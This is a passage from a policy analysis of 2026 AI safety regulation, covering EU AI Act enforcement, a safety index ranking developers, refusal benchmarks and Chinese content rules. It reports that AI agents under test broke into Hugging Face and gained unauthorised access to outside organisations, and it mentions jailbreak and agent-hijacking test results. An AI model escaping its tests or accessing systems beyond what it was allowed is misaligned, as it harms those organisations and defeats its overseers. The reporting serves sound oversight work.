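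Later in August, the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A Commission spokesman described the requests more broadly, saying that more than 30 companies had received questions about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). If Mondaq's account is right, the AI Office was looking well beyond the 20 models on the lab's list, probably at smaller providers.

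### A forecast for mid-2026

Campos predicted in August 2025 that the Code would have visible effects by mid-2026. He guessed that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of its commitments by then. He expected every developer to cover the same basic risks, describe specific scenarios, test models before release, name the people responsible for each risk and report incidents.

The first part of the forecast was largely right for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By July 2026 all three covered the Code's four main risks in a public document or a public description of one. OpenAI had also named its oversight bodies and described how it reports incidents. The three companies still published few scenarios. OpenAI wrote that it develops them, but published only short examples of what a model in each tier could do.

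Campos also expected developers to estimate the probability of serious harm and share the figures only with governments. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI stated that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but it published no figures.

Outsiders cannot check his figure of 75% because the evidence needed to do so is in the confidential model reports and framework reviews that signatories give the AI Office.

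The companies that made the White House commitments of 2023 set up addresses where people could report flaws in their models. Campos recalled that someone later tested the addresses and found that some companies replied but almost none fixed the problem. Someone reading only the companies' policies would have concluded that they had all kept this commitment.

He still thought the Code would be harder to neglect. Company representatives had told him they gave it far higher priority than voluntary promises such as the Seoul commitments. He supported the Code and his account is second-hand, but it fits the timing of the training summaries.

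Campos was least confident about protecting model weights from a developer's own staff, which he did not expect every company to achieve by mid-2026. Anthropic had narrowed its standard on insiders in May 2025, days before releasing a model that would have had to meet the original. Campos suspected that the original had proved too difficult, although Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk. The Code requires protection against insiders. OpenAI's 2026 framework lists staff screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity and restricted network access, but outsiders cannot tell from that list whether a determined employee could still copy the weights.

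## Do developers based in Europe do better on safety?

The available evidence does not suggest that European developers do better on safety, but it covers only one of them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine AI developers on safety, and Mistral, the only one from the EU, came last. American companies took the top four places but also the seventh. When researchers tested the companies' models, Mistral's again did worst, while the results for American and Chinese models overlapped.

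### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** how thoroughly the company and outsiders test its flagship model for dangerous abilities.
- **Current harms:** the model's results on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** the quality of the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities.
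- **Existential safety:** its plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** its legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** what it discloses, which voluntary commitments it has made and how it lobbies.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, with each expert covering the domains they knew best. They graded against fixed standards, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

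| Company | Head office | Score | Code of Practice | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK (US parent) | 2.01 | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | Declined | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No public position | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No public position | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | Safety chapter only | No |
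| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No public position | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | Signed | No |

No company did well. Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and the last three companies failed. The institute called Mistral's result "European dissonance" because the EU leads in regulating AI safety but its top AI company came last.

If Google DeepMind is counted as American, the five US companies average 1.78, which is 1.45 points above Mistral. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is larger, at 2.01 points, and xAI's score is closer to Mistral's than to any other American company's. Being American is therefore a weak predictor of a developer's score.

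### Why Mistral proves so little about Europe

The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* described Mistral in May 2026 as the only EU company with competitive language models. With only one company, nobody can tell whether its safety ranking reflects being European or something specific to Mistral. If the nine ranks were assigned at random, Mistral would still come last one time in nine.

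A developer's head office is also a poor guide to the rules it faces, because the AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties could even affect an American company more than a smaller European one that trains with less computing power. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company's new model, Mistral Large 4, had needed only a fraction of the computing power some competitors used, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). If a Mistral model stays below the Act's computing-power threshold and the European Commission does not designate it, the Code's safety chapter does not apply to that model, even though Mistral signed the Code.

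Google DeepMind illustrates another problem with grouping companies by location. Its head office is in London, its parent company is in California, and it sells in the EU. A researcher could reasonably classify it as British or American, and the choice would change both groups' averages.

Location may matter more through politics, since a home government can help a developer resist regulation as well as subject it to rules. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years. OpenAI, Google and Meta also lobbied to narrow the Act, so this advantage is not purely European.

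### Signing the Code and rising in the ranking

The four companies that signed the whole Code average 1.82, while the four that signed none of it average 0.89. The Code may not be the cause of this gap, since companies that already did more safety work may have been more willing to sign. The first group's average depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all had safety frameworks before the Code existed. The second group consists of Meta and three Chinese companies that publish no framework.

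Changes in rank since the institute's previous edition, in December 2025, correspond even less to which companies accepted the Code. Meta, which had declined to sign, rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI, which had accepted the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral was new to the index, so it had no earlier rank.

Meta had published a broader safety framework and a detailed report on its Muse Spark model. In the report, Meta concluded that, without safeguards, the model might substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. It added safeguards before release and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. The Code asks for this kind of reasoning, and Meta did it without signing the Code. It may have been preparing to comply with the AI Act directly, responding to California's SB 53, or following its new AI leadership, which takes catastrophic risks more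 seriously.

xAI's fall also has several explanations. Reviewers criticised it for the sexualised images that Grok produced, for gaps in its tests and for thresholds that did not determine whether it would release a model. It also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time.

Signing the Code is one of ten indicators in the index's information-sharing domain. If the experts had weighted those ten equally, signing could have added at most about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That is too little to explain the gap between the two groups, but counting it makes the comparison slightly circular. Two of the other indicators are the institute's own survey and support for a statement it promoted against developing superintelligence.

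### Does the index measure safety or disclosure?

All five companies that answered the survey rank above all four that did not. More careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may have raised their scores, and the index cannot show which. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the grades are averages of expert opinion, not the results of an audit, and that good disclosure does not show how a model will behave.

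Mistral did badly on disclosure. The institute's staff found no published safety framework, no public programme that pays people to report flaws, and no results from tests of whether Mistral Large 3, its flagship at the time, could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Mistral may have done some of this work privately, and the EU's AI Office may have seen it. But Mistral had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a framework, so its lack of disclosure is partly a broken commitment.

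The publisher's views also affect what the index measures. The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation that uses the index to put "reputational pressure" on companies. It also runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used guide to the AI Act. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the score, and Mensch has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" that help large companies keep out smaller rivals.

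Dropping that domain would not lift Mistral out of last place. It received an F in every domain except information sharing, where it got a D-minus. No company received a lower letter grade than Mistral in any domain, so on these grades, reweighting the domains could at best move it into a tie for last.

Mistral AI's size excuses some of the gaps better than others. The company hired its 100th employee only in September 2024, and The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) noted that it was smaller than its American rivals in revenue and adoption. A company of that size might not be able to run a laboratory trial with human volunteers, but it could publish a short framework, especially since it recently raised €3 billion, according to ABC Color.

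A weaker model may also need fewer tests for catastrophic abilities. But Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. If he was right, Mistral had as much reason as Anthropic to test its models' cyberattack abilities and publish the results. If he was exaggerating, Mistral has a stronger case for testing less, but the public still has no test results to check that against.

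### Mistral's account of its safety work

Mistral replied that the index suits companies that keep their models closed, whereas its own customers can download the weights and add controls. It told Axios that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that the company told AFP it complies with the AI Act.

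Open weights can lower a developer's score on the index, because one of its criteria is whether users can remove a model's safeguards by further training. But this can explain only part of Mistral's score. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their flagship models, and Alibaba publishes those of many others, yet all three ranked higher. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or its own test results.

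Open weights allow outsiders to examine a model more closely. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that thousands of model versions stripped of their safeguards already circulate. Mistral's defence is strongest for a hospital or bank that adds careful controls, and weakest for a person who downloads a model to avoid them.

Mistral is also less open about how it makes its models than its defence might suggest. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how much developers release along with their weights, judged in December 2025 that the Mistral 3 family set no new standard for openness. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing how it crawls the web for training data.

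Mistral has built safety tools that customers can add to its models. In November 2024 it introduced a moderation service that recognises eight kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and violence, as Techzine's *Mistral AI draws the card of security with moderation API* reported. In August 2026, after the index's cutoff for evidence, Mistral published a free filter called Shieldstral. A customer writes a rule as a question, such as whether a message asks for help making a weapon, and Shieldstral estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The customer can change the rule without retraining. Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches or beats filters up to seven times its size, but *Mistral met en open source Shieldstral* notes that nobody outside the company had confirmed this.

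Mensch also disagrees with his American rivals about the source of the danger. According to ABC Color, he told the radio station France Inter that the main risk was a few companies controlling the technology, and he blamed recent incidents with AI agents on poor design and supervision. *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* quotes him calling the American safety debate a cover for competitors' negligence and urging companies to build systems that contain and monitor agents. His view of safety is coherent, and containment would have helped in those incidents, but it doesn't explain why Mistral's models so readily answer harmful requests.

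### How the models behave in tests

The institute's report includes benchmark results for eight of the nine developers, all except Meta. These results depend much less on what a company chooses to publish. In the table, HELM Safety is the average of five tests, including HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. AIR-Bench gives a model 5,694 requests that would violate laws or company policies and measures how often it appropriately refuses. The final column averages tests from the Center for AI Safety, including tests of whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. It is the only column in which lower scores are better.

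| Model | HELM Safety | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | Center for AI Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
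| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Mistral Large 3 did worst in every column. On AIR-Bench, it refused 40% of the requests, while every other model refused at least 77%. OpenAI and Mistral signed the same Code, yet their models' refusal rates differ by 53 percentage points.

The table shows no similar gap between American and Chinese models. The four American models refused between 77% and 93% of the AIR-Bench requests, and the three Chinese models refused between 78% and 94%. Alibaba's Qwen had the highest HELM Safety score, although the institute gave Alibaba a D-minus overall. A company that publishes little about safety can still train a model that refuses most harmful requests.

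Mistral's average on HELM Safety may be lower partly because the model often answered one test in the wrong format. That test, a multiple-choice test of social bias, accepts only an exact answer. Mistral scored 0.14 on it, well below the 0.33 expected from random guessing among three options. Without it, Mistral's average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.80, slightly above Z.ai's on the remaining four tests, but its results on HarmBench and AIR-Bench would still be weak.

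A model with a high refusal rate can also be refusing harmless requests. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 refused the most on AIR-Bench but scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuses harmful ones. The low score may mean that it refuses too readily. Mistral scored 0.94 on XSTest, level with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its model might therefore be more useful than Z.ai's to a hospital toxicologist, but also to someone who wants to poison people.

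Timing and product design put Mistral at a further disadvantage. Mistral Large 3 dates from December 2025, several months before the newest models in the comparison. The benchmarks also test the model without any filter that a customer might add, such as Mistral's moderation service, although some customers will use it that way.

Earlier tests also found weak safeguards at Mistral. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a security company that sells protection against such failures, reported that Mistral's image-and-text model Pixtral Large was 60 times more vulnerable to producing child sexual exploitation content than OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio alone does not show how often each model failed. Mistral told Euronews (2025) that it would study the results and was working with the child-safety group Thorn on this kind of testing. Thorn said it was in discussions with Mistral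 but was not testing its models at the time.

Differences among American developers were already large before the EU AI Act's duties began. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested six models with an automated attack, using 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attack succeeded in 100% of attempts against DeepSeek R1, 96% against Meta's Llama 3.1, 86% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview. Jurisdiction cannot explain the 60-point difference between the two OpenAI models. Part of it probably comes from o1-preview's training to reason about safety rules before it answers.

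In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a clearer difference between American and Chinese models when it compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task.

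The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and it chose one Chinese developer and the two leading American ones. A comparison of Alibaba with xAI might have looked different. But the centre's result shows why the method matters, since a model that refuses a plain request may still comply when someone tries a simple trick. DeepSeek's newer model refused about as many AIR-Bench requests as Gemini, yet it lagged far behind on HarmBench, where the requests are harder to refuse.

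### When the law names the answers it wants

China's rules, by contrast, specify some of the outputs that a model must avoid. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that threatens state power or national unity. If a model produces unlawful content, the provider must remove the content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident. The EU AI Act contains no comparable requirement to retrain.

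A Chinese technical standard turns these rules into a test. To meet the 2024 version, providers had to prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Assessors would sample at least 300 from each set. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance with binding rules. Penalties in China's wider legal system include removal from app stores and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

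In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. Chinese models also refused more than American ones when the questions were in English. The gap narrowed on less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology does not fully explain the refusals.

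DeepSeek applied these limits at more than one stage. Early in 2025, users of its app saw answers about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre appear and then vanish, which points to a filter. The downloadable R1 model avoided such topics even without the app, so DeepSeek had built some of the restrictions into the weights, and people in Europe and America who downloaded the model received them too. Chinese law had thus changed a model used worldwide, much as the Brussels effect predicts for EU law. The American company Perplexity later undid the change by retraining R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics.

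Chinese developers have no comparably specific instructions on dangers such as biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute report, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or prescribes how to assess them. Alibaba's model scored 0.99 on HarmBench and DeepSeek's scored 0.68, although both companies are based in Hangzhou and face the same national law.

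The contrast suggests that a government can change what models refuse when it specifies which outputs are banned, tests for them before release and can shut down a service that fails. It does not show that specifying the outputs would be enough, because Chinese companies also censor themselves and train partly on an internet that the state has already censored. The EU's Code leaves more to the developer, so two signatories can refuse 93% and 40% of the same requests without either rate by itself breaking a rule.

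European lawmakers could copy the method without the censorship by naming a few dangerous outputs and limiting needless refusals. They have taken a step in this direction by banning systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Biological and cyber risks are harder to define this way, because the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. A fixed list of test questions would also tempt developers to train their models for the test, and a model that passed could still fail when someone rephrased the request.

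## What has EU enforcement changed since August 2026?

EU enforcement has given the AI Office more information about frontier developers, but it has led to no publicly known change in how they train, test or release their models. By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent two rounds of questions but had not announced a formal investigation, a corrective order or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

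### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office usually begins with a formal request for information. According to Mondaq, the office must state the request's legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

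| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Obtain access to a model and test it | None announced |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to end a breach or reduce a risk | None announced |
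| Removal from the market (Article 93) | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Penalise a breach or a failure to cooperate | None announced |

The Commission can impose a fine without first using all its other powers. For example, if a developer told the AI Office that outside experts had tested its new model when only its own staff had, the Commission could fine the developer for the misleading answer without showing that the model was dangerous.

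The AI Office was already supervising providers before August 2026 through talks about compliance, which had been under way since 2025. The European Commission called these talks its "first tool of choice" and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found the earlier approach very cooperative. Since August the AI Office has been able to compel a company that stops cooperating, but if a company was already making changes during the talks, its practices might not visibly shift at that date.

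The AI Office also has new ways to learn about possible breaches. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with AI providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. A well-documented complaint could give the AI Office grounds for a formal request.

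### The first requests

The first requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Borak reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their safety and security measures, use of independent testers and monitoring of models after release. The providers that had published no detailed training summary received questions about copyright and training data.

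The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* reported that the Commission had asked all the large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about their safety measures.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the security questions to the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The panel had met specially that day to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor new models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

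Virkkunen announced at a conference in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She also warned that competition could lead companies to neglect safety, and said they were not putting enough time and resources into testing.

A developer's answers to the questions about outside testing could reveal more than it publishes, including how often it relies on the Code of Practice's two exceptions to such testing. The AI Office could then ask the developer for its reasons.

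### The agent incidents

AI agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said on 31 July (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials did not say what the companies had told them, but expected more information. The Commission could not yet fine either company, although the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year. The companies may therefore have come forward because of the duty, or because they faced a public scandal and wanted to speak to regulators first.

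Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious, telling journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that requests for information always come first and that opening an investigation remained possible.

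She also revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, this time specifically about the incidents. It was still analysing the replies to its first requests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Commission spokesperson's account of the new questions:

- How many incidents had occurred, and where had they affected the EU?
- How had the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response?
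- Were new frontier models becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested?

Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the AI Office still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

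This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to report their own incidents. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and the developer's monitoring misses it, the Code's reporting period does not start until the developer finds out. Better monitoring would help in such a case, whereas a shorter reporting deadline would not.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Because the incidents happened during tests, some legal experts conclude that the AI Office has no power over them. But a Commission official told reporters that although the rules do not apply during testing, they do if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading could lead to the first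 court battles over the Act.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, and that this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected their claim in The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the EU can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects its internal market.

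The Commission's position makes practical sense, because a stolen database does the same harm whether the agent that took it was on sale or being tested. But the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, so harm in the EU does not by itself remove it. The Commission has a better argument in the text of Article 2, which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. A developer could reply that it had planned a closed test and that an accidental escape does not turn it into a real-world one.

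The exemption offers little protection to a developer that was testing a model already on sale in Europe. If the model was unreleased when it escaped, the AI Office could still ask how the developer had assessed and reduced the risk that the escape revealed once the model is placed on the EU market.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may finish testing a model and give it to its own staff long before customers can use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. California's SB 53 explicitly covers the catastrophic risks of internal use, while the AI Act does not mention internal use by name.

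*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines how the Act might apply anyway. Matteo Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote the memorandum before the incidents. He first points out that the Act covers companies that put AI systems "into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gave an unreleased coding agent to engineers in its Dublin office would arguably have put the agent into service in the EU without selling it to anyone.

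He also considers whether the Dublin office would count as a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. The Act covers deployers located in the EU. Its rule on output used in the EU might also apply if engineers in California used the agent to write software for the Dublin office.

These arguments concern AI systems, which are products built around models. The duties to test for and reduce systemic risk fall on providers of general-purpose models, and the Act's clause on scope mentions only placing those models on the market. Recital 97, which has less legal force than an article, partly closes this gap. It treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital excludes some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

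Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers internal use unless the company develops and uses the model solely for scientific research and development. The Act would still not cover testing before internal use. His reading would therefore extend the Act to an agent that staff already used for everyday work, but not, by itself, to an agent that escaped during its first tests.

The research exception could matter most for models that help build their successors. A developer might call that work scientific research, while a regulator might see it as ordinary product development for a company that sells AI. The Code already lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and calls for signatories to report how they use a model to develop other models. If the exception covered this work, the AI Office could have no authority over a highly capable model until the company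 decided to sell it.

### Who got access to the models?

Before August, the Commission depended on developers to let it examine their most capable models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities, but had not obtained access. Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

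Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier responded that the Commission would use its coming powers to ensure access to Mythos from August if needed, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access.

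Britain's AI Security Institute had meanwhile tested Mythos directly, although Britain has no law comparable to the AI Act. A government can therefore get access without a legal right to it if a developer trusts the testers and values their work. But the institute depends on the developer's continued cooperation, whereas the AI Office can now demand access and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

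The EU tested Mythos only after months of delay that followed the US export controls, and an EU official admitted that the same thing could happen again. The AI Act gives the Commission power over Anthropic, but not over the US government. If the US government forbids a company to share a model with foreigners and the Commission demands access, the company cannot obey both. An agreement between the US and the EU could resolve that conflict, but fining the company would not.

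Giving a regulator access also creates a security risk, because someone could steal a dangerous model from the regulator as well as from its developer. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect any model it received, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. A developer might reasonably have more trust in an institute that already had experience with such models than in a regulator still deciding which departments would get access.

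### Changes that companies or the Commission link to the EU

The Commission says its rules are working because they have forced AI providers to hand over information, but Regnier declined to say what they had provided. The public record supports a few specific claims:

- **Answers to formal requests:** Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied to the safety questions sent in August.
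- **Incident reports:** She also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires.
- **Compliance talks:** The Commission says it held these talks so that providers would improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It has not named an improvement that resulted.

All three concern what the regulator learns or hopes to achieve. Neither the Commission nor any frontier developer has publicly identified a change to a model's training, testing, security or release that resulted from EU enforcement since August. The previously missing training-content summaries that appeared shortly before fines became possible are better evidence of the law's influence, but they are documents rather than changes in practice. OpenAI's pause in September was a change in practice, but no regulator is known to have ordered it.

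Companies may have made changes despite the lack of public examples. They may have told the AI Office about new safeguards in confidence, and four months is a short time for a regulator to question dozens of companies and study their answers. The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic cover what they changed after the incidents. Their replies could identify the changes, but the companies might have made them even without EU oversight, to prevent another embarrassing escape.

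### Staff and political will

The AI Office has few people for enforcement. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the end of July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In October, The New Indian Express put the total at about 125, which is lower than in June despite the additions, so the counts probably cover different groups of staff.

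Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 new people joined the 40 already working on safety, the AI Office would have less than half that number. The Scientific Panel and specialised outside firms can help test models, but AI Office staff still have to decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough and defend that decision in court.

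These limits force the AI Office to choose which risks to pursue. In Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against "headline-driven" enforcement that focuses on cyberattacks and loss of control and neglects fundamental rights. The known safety questions do focus on security, outside testing and monitoring. That is understandable after a summer in which AI agents escaped, but it makes early attention to discrimination or manipulation less likely.

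Political pressure could also stop the AI Office from using its stronger powers. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use them fully against American companies, because Europe depends on American technology. If developers expect this too, the threat of a fine or a ban will influence them less than the text of the Act suggests.

By early December, the AI Office was not known to have done more than ask questions. On 16 November it updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, and the Scientific Panel met again a week later. Pour Demain, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell had urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, since the strictest duties still depend largely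 on what companies declare about their own models.

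## Can any of these differences be credited to regulation?

Researchers can credit regulation with some documents, such as the summaries of training content that developers published shortly before fines became possible. Regulators have also changed what data some developers use, as when the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts. Nobody has yet shown that a law made a frontier developer test a model more thoroughly or train it to refuse more requests. The laws may have had little effect on these practices, but a large effect could leave much the same evidence, because when a developer applies an EU rule worldwide, there is no difference between regions to compare.

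### One practice observed, one missing

Let Y(1) be a developer's safety practice with a rule in force, and Y(0) what the same developer would have done at the same time without it. The rule's effect is Y(1) − Y(0).

Suppose a developer tests a new model for 20 days under the EU's Code of Practice and would otherwise have tested it for 15. The Code's effect is five extra days of testing. If the developer would have tested for 20 days anyway, the effect is zero, even though the developer complies in full. The effect could be negative if the developer would have tested for 30 days but its managers took the Code's 20 as enough.

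Outsiders may learn about the 20 days, but not what the developer would have done without the rule. Researchers estimate that from comparisons, such as the same developer before the rule, a developer that the rule doesn't cover, or the same product in another region. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the comparison matches what the developer would have done.

### Why dates and documents mislead

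Some practices existed before the rule that now requires them. Anthropic published capability thresholds in September 2023, and the Code made measurable risk tiers compulsory for its signatories 22 months later. Treating the resemblance between the two in METR's comparison as evidence of the Code's influence would get the order backwards, an error economists call reverse causation.

Developers also helped to draft the Code. They could argue against any demand they would find expensive, so the final text may contain mostly what they were already willing to do. In that case, near-perfect compliance would show that the Code was easy to follow. Comparing the successive drafts with the companies' comments could show which demands were dropped and at whose request.

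A company may act before a rule applies. Anthropic published its framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025, so a study that began counting on 1 January 2026 would treat the framework as something Anthropic did without the law. An earlier start date would capture more of this early compliance, but also more changes unrelated to the law. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains the same problem with the GDPR, which the EU passed in April 2016 but enforced only from May 2018.

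Rules and shocks have also arrived close together. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Illinois enacted its audit law and the Commission gained the power to fine developers. If a developer tightened the security around its agents that September, any of these events could explain it. They may also have reinforced one another, since the threat of a fine is more credible after a scandal. To isolate the AI Act's effect, a researcher would have to estimate what the developer would have done after the same break-in and Illinois law, but without the Act.

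The number of frontier developers is so small that one company's decision can reverse a result. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how developers explain changes to their safety frameworks. In revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, a reader could not fully identify 60% of the material changes to commitments from the company's own explanation. In later revisions the share was 67%. Zhu draws no causal conclusion because the comparison covers three revisions before the law took effect and five after.

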